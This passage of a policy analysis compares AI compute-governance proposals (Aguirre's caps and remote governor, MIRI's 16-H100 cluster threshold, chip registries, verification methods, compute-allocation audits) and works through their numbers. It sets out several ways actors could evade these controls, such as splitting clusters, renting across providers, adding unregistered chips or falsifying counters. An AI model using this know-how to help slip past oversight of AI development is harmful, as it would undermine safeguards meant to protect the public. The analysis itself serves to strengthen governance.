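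That estimate looks far too high. It uses a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token. Language models need only about two operations per parameter for each token, so the leaked figure would imply a model with 280 trillion parameters, about 700 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At seven tokens a second, the pace Aguirre uses for human thought, Llama would need about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A system at the cap could run about 1.7 million copies at that pace, even at 10% utilisation. If the models were good enough, that many copies would come close to the superintelligence the cap is supposed to prevent. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the training cap.

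### Which computations count

A training cap is easy to dodge if each run counts separately, because a developer can train one model up to the limit and use its answers to train the next. In *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, Aguirre closes this loophole with a "compute causal graph". For any output of a model, the graph contains every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model produced some of the data, the computation behind that model counts too, and the tracing continues back until it reaches input that a person has significantly changed. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

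Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^26. Neither run exceeds the cap, but the smaller model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^27, so it is illegal. Fine-tuning likewise adds to the original model's total.

Trial runs that a person looks at and discards don't count, which gives developers a reason to keep a person in that role. If an employee picked the best of ten candidates, only one would count, whereas all ten would presumably count if software did the picking, since each could have changed the choice.

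Web text is a harder case because AI models now write some of it. Aguirre mentions a claim of 10%, which he couldn't verify. On a strict reading, a new model inherits the training computation of every AI model whose unedited text is in its data. Five such models at 2 × 10^26 FLOP each would use up the cap before training began. A workable standard would need an exemption, and Aguirre leaves the details to standards bodies such as the US agency NIST.

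The speed cap has a similar problem. Aguirre suggests that the speed of the whole cluster is a good approximation for a model running steadily. This could be very inaccurate for a chatbot with a million users, because the strict definition would count their conversations separately, since one normally can't affect another.

A regulator can't recover this history from a finished model, because the model's size and training data give an estimate of the compute used in its own training run but not in the runs that produced the data. The plan therefore also requires reports from the "custodian" of the hardware. *Close the Gates* specified that the custodian is or includes the chip manufacturer. The 2025 version drops this, so "custodian" now most naturally means the owner or operator.

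The custodian reports the total computation its machines have performed, and the agency can compare this with the training runs developers have registered. If a data centre performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and its customers registered runs adding up to 10^26, somebody would have to account for the other 2 × 10^26. Much of it might be ordinary use of finished models.

A developer could still evade this check by renting from ten companies in turn and doing a tenth of a forbidden run with each. The agency could add up the parts only if the reports included the customer's name, but the appendix requires only totals.

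### The remote governor

Aguirre's plan puts the duty on hardware manufacturers that operate in the United States or do business with its government, whereas ControlAI's compute licence puts it on cloud companies and data centres. Manufacturers would have to build their chips and software so that any high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The governor receives telemetry (automatic readings of how much the chips are computing) and requests to compute more.

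For example, suppose a company has 2,000 H100s in one cluster and the governor allows it 10^23 FLOP at a time. At 50% utilisation, the cluster would use up this allowance in about 28 hours. Before then, the chips send their operation counts and request more. Each chip signs its counts with a secret key so that the governor can verify their source. The governor either sends a signed licence or withholds it, in which case the chips stop. The company reports the total to the agency, which keeps a database of all training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

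Aguirre argues that this is less intrusive than it sounds because the governor needs no access to data or models, and owners would not have to move their chips to inspected sites.

But a governor that sees only operation counts can't tell whether the chips are training one huge model or running many small ones. This matters little for a cluster just above the line, which would need over 30 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would reach it in less than eight months. For a cluster of that size, the governor would have to demand more evidence or rely on the owner's statement about which model the computation went into.

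### Where the number comes from

Aguirre asserts the 10^18 figure without deriving it. He uses it both for the governor and as the running speed above which developers must report a model's computation. In a footnote, he converts it into about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at a cost of $5 million. He notes that such a cluster would take several months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the other reporting threshold. At full theoretical speed, it would take 116 days. The two thresholds are therefore consistent, but this doesn't explain why either is right.

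The line was most likely set as a fixed fraction of the speed cap. It is a hundredth of that cap, just as 10^25 FLOP is a hundredth of the training cap. *Close the Gates* gives its registration limit as "N/100 yottaFLOP" (a yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP), apparently meaning a hundredth of the eventual cap. If so, the line is based on a speed cap that has no derivation either. The same ratio applied to the earlier speed limit of 10^16 FLOP/s would give 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a third of the speed of one RTX 4090 gaming card.

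The footnote also seems to mix precisions. Aguirre recommends counting 16-bit operations, and at 16 bits a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so about 440 B200s would reach the line. His figure of 100 fits the B200's 4-bit speed. An owner of 200 B200s would be at less than half the line if 16-bit operations are counted, but at twice the line by his figure.

### From an American pause to an international agency

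The plan has four steps, and the United States could take the first alone. The executive branch would cite national security and ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the country, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The last group is smaller than Aguirre probably intends, since most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. The government would also urge other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused.

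The second step, within about a year, is domestic regulation. An executive order or an existing agency would introduce the database of training runs, the requirements for chipmakers and the custodians' reports.

In the third step, the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each signatory holds its chipmakers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. Custodians report to the new agency as well as their own government, and export controls restrict non-signatories' access to high-end chips.

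In the fourth step, the hardware reports its use directly to the international agency, which would make it harder for a government to alter the figures. The agency and the signatories agree on computation limits, which then become law in each country. The agency can lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers can offer something like provable safety guarantees. Aguirre doesn't say whether lowering them needs the signatories' consent.

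He doesn't give a formula for reductions either, but he cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the equivalent of the March 2025 cap would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and 10^25 by 2030. Aguirre concedes that a computation limit wouldn't stay useful for long if the most capable AI improved this quickly. It is also unclear whether the agency could lower the 10^18 line, which belongs to the rules for hardware. Even if the line didn't change, Aguirre expects ever smaller clusters to reach it as chips get faster, perhaps eventually single chips.

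*Close the Gates* would have required owners to get the agency's permission for each block of computation, so the agency could have enforced a limit by refusing. The 2025 version keeps the direct reports but drops this requirement. That leaves the off-switch with the governor, which for most of the world's AI chips would by default be Nvidia, an American company.

China would have reason to object to remote shutdown controlled by one party, and Ansari expects many states to reject such an arrangement. Aguirre answers that a licence could require signatures from several governors. Ansari rates joint approval of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled way to choose the signatories or handle one that doesn't respond.

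### What the chips can do in 2026

Aguirre wrote that the relevant chips already had the hardware for a first version. He thought that software and firmware updates could meet many of the requirements but that a robust system would need new generations of chips. Ansari's April 2026 ratings of 20 hardware mechanisms suggest that the first version would be weak.

| What the plan needs | What exists in 2026 | Ansari's rating |
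|---|---|---|
| Proof of a chip's identity | Keys fused into the H100 at the factory | Near-term, using existing commercial features |
| Proof of its location | H100 security features that could support it | Near-term, using software |
| A secure count of operations | H100 counters designed for debugging | Needs research and development |
| A stop when permission expires | Detailed designs | Needs research and development |
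| A limit on which chips can connect | No chips with such a limit | Speculative |

Location verification is the most promising method. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes this among the methods that the United States could introduce in about a year.

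A signed reply is useful because a dummy server can't sign a message with a real chip's key. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors.

Counting is harder because, although the H100 already counts its operations, the counters are accessible through firmware and Nvidia didn't design them to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. They might be good enough for a cooperative company under domestic law, but not for a government suspected of cheating. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers had started when Aguirre published his plan, enough of these chips would be in use between late 2030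 and early 2033, but his second step allows about one year.

The governor's permission is required only in a large cluster, so the governor must know how many chips are linked together. Aguirre's solution is for each chip to store a list of the other chips it may connect to. The 10^18 line depends on this feature more than any other, but it is also the furthest from being available, and no existing chip has it. Until one does, the governor would have to rely on sales records and the owner's declaration. Knowing the chips' locations helps only a little, since 2,000 chips near one city could be one cluster or fifty.

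Aguirre also doesn't define "high-speed". An owner could split 2,000 H100s into three groups with slow links between them and argue that each group is below the line. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, so slow links no longer rule out joint training, at least for small models.

Older chips are a separate problem. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), many chips already in use lack the firmware needed to add location checks or expiring licences, and this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. Developers are also getting better at combining different kinds of chip in one training run, so someone could keep a tracked cluster just below the line and add unregistered older chips to it.

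*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends requiring the next generation of chips to prove their location to work, while governments search for existing stockpiles. Aguirre's plan covers only the first of these. Koopmanschap and Barten find that it includes a chip registry and production tracking, but no on-site inspectors or measures for detecting hidden clusters. If an owner of a few thousand older chips reported nothing, the authorities would have little evidence of them except old sales records.

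## The MIRI draft agreement and its threshold of 16 H100 chips

The MIRI draft agreement would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, a far lower threshold than those of ControlAI and Aguirre. It gives four reasons for this number, one of which is a calculation, while ControlAI and Aguirre don't explain how they chose theirs.

### From eight chips to 16

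*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a book for general readers by MIRI's founder and its president, gave eight chips as an example threshold before the draft agreement set it at 16. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an international authority to monitor AI chips, and they think a low threshold would be safest. In their example, people could own eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, but it would be illegal to have nine "in your garage, unmonitored by the international authority". As under the draft agreement, an owner who accepted monitoring could keep the ninth chip.

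The limit of eight H100s is more an illustration than a finding, and both the book and its website introduce the number with the word "say". A page on the website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, argues for a low limit because one that is too high could kill everyone, while one that is too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, who would need at least $270,000 to buy nine H100s. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see no point in working out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

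This reasoning supports a low limit but does not determine how low it should be. It favours four chips over eight, and one over four, until the rule hurts enough people to matter. It also depends on how one expects AI to develop. *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of the book, traces the chip rules to specific beliefs, including the belief that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that could improve its own code until the amount of hardware it had hardly mattered. Many other safety researchers expect more gradual progress, with several chances to notice and correct mistakes. They see a threshold that is somewhat too high as a recoverable error, and a limit of eight chips as needlessly strict.

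According to Collier, more mainstream safety organisations also think MIRI's policies can't be implemented and would wreck the world economy if they were. The economic complaint applies more to MIRI's bans on training and research than to its cluster threshold, since monitored data centres could keep running existing models. The doubt about implementation is harder to answer, and MIRI partly shares it.

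The book's website also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which raises the figure to 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote to its *Article II*, this is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. The annotations describe many of the draft's numbers as best guesses that need further study.

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version as a report. It keeps the threshold, the training limits and most of the reasoning, but changes who would run the agreement. The first draft had an International Superintelligence Agency open to all countries, with a 15-member council that took most decisions by majority vote. The report has a coalition led by the United States and China, which are the only initial members of its council and must both agree to every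 decision. A shorter version presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI keeps the threshold at 16 chips.

### What the definition covers

*Article II* defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" whose combined computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s. A set of chips is a networked cluster if it meets any one of the three tests described earlier (shared location, links above 25 gigabits per second, or joint work). The drafters' examples include a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google TPUs and every supercomputer.

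Those examples are all well above the threshold, but the wording is less clear for cases closer to it. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" doesn't require the chips to be networked, so a company with one H100 in each of 17 cities would own a covered cluster. This is probably not the intended reading, because the draft lets owners keep smaller stockpiles outside declared facilities as long as they don't combine them or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring.

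The draft agreement also has a gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Its definition covers clusters above 16, while its permission to keep chips unmonitored applies to capacity below 16. Neither provision covers two standard servers with eight H100s each. This would be easy to fix, but two full servers are among the most likely hardware for a small laboratory to own.

Gaming computers are a harder case because the draft also covers hardware that people can repurpose for AI. The draft counts chips in the same place together, and an RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of an H100's 16-bit speed, so a college computer room with 50 such cards would exceed the threshold. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, whose writers would have to decide whether to exempt such rooms.

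With newer chips, a single server can exceed the threshold. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so a standard server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s.

### The training limits behind the number

The cluster threshold supports three limits on training. Developers need approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold). Runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) are illegal unless the authority has made an exception. The third limit bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training normally means further training of a model after its main training run, but in the draft it also covers any training of a model that existed before the agreement.

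MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these choices, which are meant to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. "Scaling laws" describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as training computation grows, but they don't show which practical abilities the model will have, and they hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

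The draft agreement therefore sets the ban below the training compute of strong models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Another reason for caution was that companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their best models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. A run at the Strict Threshold would cost only about a million dollars, so cost alone would not deter many companies or governments.

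The ban is less severe than it looks, because the drafters assumed that it would take effect one or two years later and estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. On those assumptions, the largest legal model on the first day would match one that took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2025. It would be roughly as capable as DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B, and perhaps somewhat better. MIRI notes that more recent data suggest faster progress, which would make the ban even less severe.

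The reasons for 10^22 are more practical. Models of that size have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident. Monitoring everything above it would also let the authority track how capable models of each size were becoming, in case some banned research continued.

In the first version, a developer could cross the 10^22 line if the agency hadn't responded within 30 days. The report replaced this with the joint American and Chinese approval described earlier. This gives the authority more control, but it also gives a developer with an undeclared cluster more reason to keep it secret.

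The post-training limit deals with models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. The drafters accept that people will keep using these models but want to stop anyone from changing them substantially. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is less than 0.3% of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

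### How well 16 chips fit the limits

Scher and colleagues give the fit with the training limits as their first reason for choosing 16. Their calculation assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, settings they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the real speed of the cluster is:

**16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s**

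Dividing 10^22 FLOP by this speed gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. The same method gives the times for the post-training limit and for two other cluster sizes that come up in the argument over the threshold:

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 10^24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
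| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 H100s | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |

Scher and colleagues conclude that someone could feasibly exceed the Monitored Threshold on undeclared chips, but that reaching the Strict Threshold would be somewhat impractical. MIRI describes a two-year run as unprecedentedly long and thinks the authorities might detect it. At 20% utilisation, the same run would take five years. However, the newest chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which would halve the times in the table if developers learned to train well at that precision.

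A limit of 16 chips is a fairly cautious way to protect the Strict Threshold. The limit could be 32 chips if a violator would wait no more than a year to reach that threshold.

The 16-chip threshold fits poorly with the draft's other two limits. An owner of 16 undeclared H100s could exceed the post-training limit in about ten weeks, starting from a public model that took far more computation to train than the draft now allows. Ordinary training of the largest public models would need more memory than 16 H100s have, but many smaller models would fit. The drafters' calculation leaves out the post-training limit.

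No cluster rule can practically enforce the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. For a run of that size to last a year, the cluster threshold would have to be about a third of an H100, or one RTX 4090, which would require people to register gaming computers.

Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors check that a developer uses only approved techniques, so that nobody benefits from algorithms developed in violation of the research ban. MIRI calls its limits a gamble, partly because they assume that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence even with illegal new algorithms. But a developer with 16 undeclared chips could perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year with no inspector to check the methods. The limits therefore depend on the assumption that even this amount, about 50 times the monitoring threshold, isn't enough.

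### The other reasons for 16

The drafters' second reason is that a threshold of 16 is "plausibly sufficient" to stop AI from becoming more capable, as long as the ban on AI research also holds. They judge that whatever someone can train on 16 H100s in a realistic time "probably poses minimal risk". They give no calculation to support this judgement, and it depends heavily on the research ban. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after one year about five chips could do what 16 could do at the start.

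The threshold would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. A few old games consoles would not reach the threshold. Academic researchers, however, would be among the first people affected. In its 2026 summary of the draft, MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The price of reaching the threshold is also falling. At the $50,000 per B200 implied by Aguirre's figures, seven B200s would provide almost the same computing power for $350,000.

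The last reason is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower threshold would be even less feasible. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website give the same four reasons in almost the same words, so the case for the threshold didn't change when the drafters rewrote the agreement's institutions.

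The threshold must be low enough to limit danger, which is why its fit with the training limits and its sufficiency matter. It must also be high enough to be feasible, given the effect on hobbyists and the difficulty of detection. Ideally, a range of numbers would meet both requirements.

MIRI's own figures suggest that no threshold offers both reliable detection and a wide margin of safety. If clusters become quite difficult to find below about 100 chips, a threshold that inspectors could enforce with confidence would be at least that high. But 100 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, about as long as an ordinary commercial training run. MIRI chose the wider margin of safety, writing that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable" and that it chose not to give much priority to ease of monitoring.

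A threshold that inspectors can't fully enforce may still be useful. It would require honest owners to register, give police a reason to investigate suspicious purchases, and give employees grounds to report an undeclared cluster. It would do much less against a government hiding its own clusters.

### The argument for 64 chips

One reader of the proposal objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low and that about 64 would be low enough. The reader argued that the largest training runs at the time, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had caused no catastrophe, so the agreement could safely allow smaller ones. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match those runs, far longer than any ban is likely to last.

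The reader then calculated a threshold, assuming that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a frontier model tenfold, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that an undeclared cluster should take about 50 years to perform it. Sixty-four H100s at 50% utilisation would take 49.5 years.

The drafters replied that the disagreement came mostly from the training limit. They wanted to keep people from reaching 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs, and 64 chips could reach it in six months at their settings. They also recommended basing the calculation on 8-bit training, since developers had begun to use it. That change alone would reduce the reader's answer from 64 chips to about 32.

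The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms also looks small. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would exceed it in about two years, so it would cover a 50-year ban only if the research restrictions worked almost perfectly.

Still, the objection has some force, because the draft lets people keep using models that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A secretly trained model that was weaker than these would add little danger. It would be a serious threat if its developer had found better training methods, which the research ban is supposed to prevent. Someone who trusts the ban could accept a threshold of 64 chips without much worry. The drafters don't trust it completely, so they chose the lower number in case it fails.

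Treating past training runs as proof of safety also has a weakness. The largest run to date will always look safe until one causes a disaster, so a threshold based on it would rise with each larger model that caused none. MIRI's approach avoids this by staying below the frontier, but it forbids many runs that would have been harmless.

### Bringing clusters in by stages

The draft gives countries 120 days from the start of the agreement to find and list every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues also offer a slower alternative for small clusters. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to comply in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Smaller ones would follow in unspecified later steps. The search for small sites could then wait until intelligence services were better at detecting them.

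They acknowledge that lowering the limit in stages might give governments more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The added risk depends on when the later steps take effect. If all of them fell within the original 120 days, owners of small clusters would have no extra time. If the last one came two years later, a government could legally keep many clusters just under the current limit and hide some of them before the limit dropped far enough to cover them. The draft forbids owners to split up clusters to escape the rules, but inspectors would struggle to prove that someone had split a cluster they had never seen.

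A staged timetable would also do little to prevent forbidden training in the meantime. At the drafters' settings, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. The training ban would already apply to the cluster's owner, but no one would have to report the cluster until the next step.

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years, so a gap that negotiators leave because of weak detection can last a long time.

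### Lowering the threshold to eight

The drafters say the threshold of 16 might need to come down, for example to eight H100-equivalents, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares used in their book. Eight H100s fill one standard server, so an owner with a second server would have to declare both. On the largest cluster exempt from declaration, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP would then take four years, and a forbidden amount of post-training about five months. However, these smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

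The agreement's technical body would keep the 16-chip threshold under review, partly by testing models that developers had trained legally. If models of a given size became more capable than expected, that would be evidence that research was continuing somewhere and that 16 chips could now do more harm.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. Owners have 120 days to comply when the agreement begins, and the draft sets no separate deadline for clusters covered by a later change. An emergency cut might therefore expire before many newly covered owners had moved their chips.

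The cut would need the council's approval to last longer. The first draft gave the council's 15 members 24 hours to reach a consensus and then let a majority decide. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each have a veto. They argue that requiring consensus protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The veto applies equally to reductions, so either government could keep the threshold at 16 chips even after better algorithms had made clusters of that size dangerous.

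## Proposals that track chips or companies instead of setting a cluster size

Several plans for controlling AI hardware don't set a cluster size, unlike those from ControlAI, Aguirre and MIRI. Some would record who owns each advanced chip, however few the owner has. Others describe how inspectors could check compliance with an agreement but let negotiators decide which clusters to cover. The newest plans, from November 2026, would audit how leading AI companies divide their computing power between research and other work.

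### Registries of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that didn't meet the safety standards of a new international AI agency.

Members would give each chip a unique ID and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. Later stages would make the last recorded holder responsible for a chip that goes missing, add random audits, and require security features in new chips.

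The registry needs no cluster-size threshold because it tracks each chip individually. Belfield instead limits it to state-of-the-art AI chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so it would not affect most computer owners.

The plan also targets much larger projects than the MIRI draft does. Belfield wants to control the biggest training runs, which by 2030 might take 10^29 FLOP and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Anyone diverting chips for such a run would need so many that random audits would probably catch them. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training let developers use less hardware. MIRI sets a lower threshold because it worries about those developments.

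A registry that starts with these six companies would also have a gap in China. Huawei, which designs its own AI chips, isn't one of the six, and Belfield expects the international agency to consist of American allies, without China.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above some total amount of computation. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that other proposals cite, but leaves the choice to a governing body. A panel of experts would revise the limit using broad tests of AI capability. If a new model matched an older one's score with less computation, the panel could lower the limit. Neither ControlAI nor Aguirre offers a method for doing this.

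Most of the paper's mechanisms come from a 2024 report by MIRI on verifying AI agreements. Chipmakers would report how many advanced chips they produce, the chips' specifications and who buys them. A second registry would track each chip's owner, location and declared purpose after the sale. Cloud companies would check the identity and plans of customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power.

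Al Ramiah and colleagues also want limits built into the chips, but these are hard to design. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, a single H100 would take about 640 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a limit of that size on each chip would never stop anyone. A limit of 10^21 FLOP would stop each chip after 23 days, but in that time 10,000 chips could together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP without any chip exceeding its limit.

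In one proposal, a secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to the chip's results, recording how much computation went into them. The next chip would add its own computation to the total and pass it on, so the chips could stop when the whole run reaches the limit. This hardware doesn't exist yet and would take several years to develop.

A quicker option is to license each chip for a fixed amount of computation at a time, as Aguirre's governor would. Firmware updates could add this to existing chips within about a year, though a skilled owner might defeat them. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that splitting up a training run could get around limits on single chips, and suggest that limits on cluster size may also be needed.

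### Verification plans that leave the number to negotiators

Akash Wasil co-wrote the 2023 treaty that left "large concentrations" of chips undefined. His 2024 paper with Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. A country could use five of them without anyone's permission, including satellite images, whistleblowers and customs records. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and need the host country's consent. The other two need chips that report their location or forbidden uses.

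Wasil and colleagues leave the limits on data centres to the agreement itself, because its form would depend on how AI and its risks develop. They warn that estimates based on electricity use may reveal only large violations, and that an owner could hide a data centre inside a power plant or spread its chips over many small sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a more definite scale, with methods designed for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Chips under one owner's control count together, even if they are in many different places. The paper also suggests that checking only much larger projects, with hundreds of thousands of chips, may be more practical.

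They propose six largely independent ways of checking what owners declare:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each should help to show both that declared chips are doing what their owner says and that nobody has a large hidden cluster.

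Baker and colleagues decline to give an exact threshold because doing so might suggest that the number had special significance. A slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time, and slightly less computation tends to produce a slightly worse model. They leave it to policymakers to set and update a precise figure.

A low cluster-size threshold would be difficult to enforce. A hundred high-end gaming cards have the same 8-bit speed as 33 H100s, so inspectors enforcing a limit in the tens of H100s would have to be confident that nobody had secretly put 100 gaming cards together.

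Several of the six methods also work less well on small projects. A few chips doing forbidden work could fall within the sensors' margin of error. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom might report a violation, whereas a handful of trusted people could run 16 chips.

Any threshold also needs a safety margin, because an owner can break the rules in two ways at once. If the limit is 2,000 chips, an owner could hide a cluster of 1,500 and secretly use another 1,500 in a declared data centre for the same project. Each part is below the limit, but together they exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for each kind of violation at half the limit, here 1,000 chips, which would catch both.

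They don't expect any fixed limit on computation to hold forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. A threshold in the thousands suits that aim better than it suits MIRI's aim of preventing the capabilities from arising.

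*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes by contrast that developers can train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, a limit on the size of each data centre would achieve little. The report concludes that an agreement must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Harack and colleagues propose installing simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres. Governments would also build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could test each other's declarations without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. The cost would depend heavily on the number of sites, since every covered data centre would need the devices.

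### Reports on how companies use their chips

The most recent alternative, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starts with companies. It offers ideas for American regulation that could later expand into international coordination. The paper responds to an open letter from the summer of 2026, in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that also published a plan for an international slowdown. They think slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less worth stealing.

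*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes, as a first step, that frontier AI companies, those developing the most capable models, regularly report how they use their computing power. Outside auditors would check the reports.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all the computing power it uses, in chip-hours. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would count along with Nvidia's, and the company would convert all usage into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. A log entry for a research job would show who ran it, when, on which chips, and with what code and data.

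The company would then sort the work into "capabilities" and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, producing data for them and testing better algorithms. Serving customers doesn't count, unless the company later trains on the model's outputs. A public report might appear every two weeks, describing perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work.

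No cluster size is necessary because the reports give shares of a company's computing power. Limiting the share used for capabilities would slow research without taking any chips away. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company cuts this share from 66% to 20% and uses 51% of its computing power to serve customers.

The limit would give companies a strong reason to relabel their research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) notes that the most robust definition would cover everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield would exempt some safety research and product development, but they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI.

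Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough for slowing a company down, but the error would be far too large for a ban. If it is a share of total computing power, a company with a million H100s could misuse 60,000 of them. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, in less than ten hours.

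The AI Futures Project doesn't present the reports as a substitute for a treaty. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't prevent disaster, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting, naming MIRI's agreement as one of two options.

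### A university with 40 H100s

Suppose a university owns 40 H100s, which would have cost about $1.2 million in 2025. They fill five standard servers in one building, and researchers in several departments share them.

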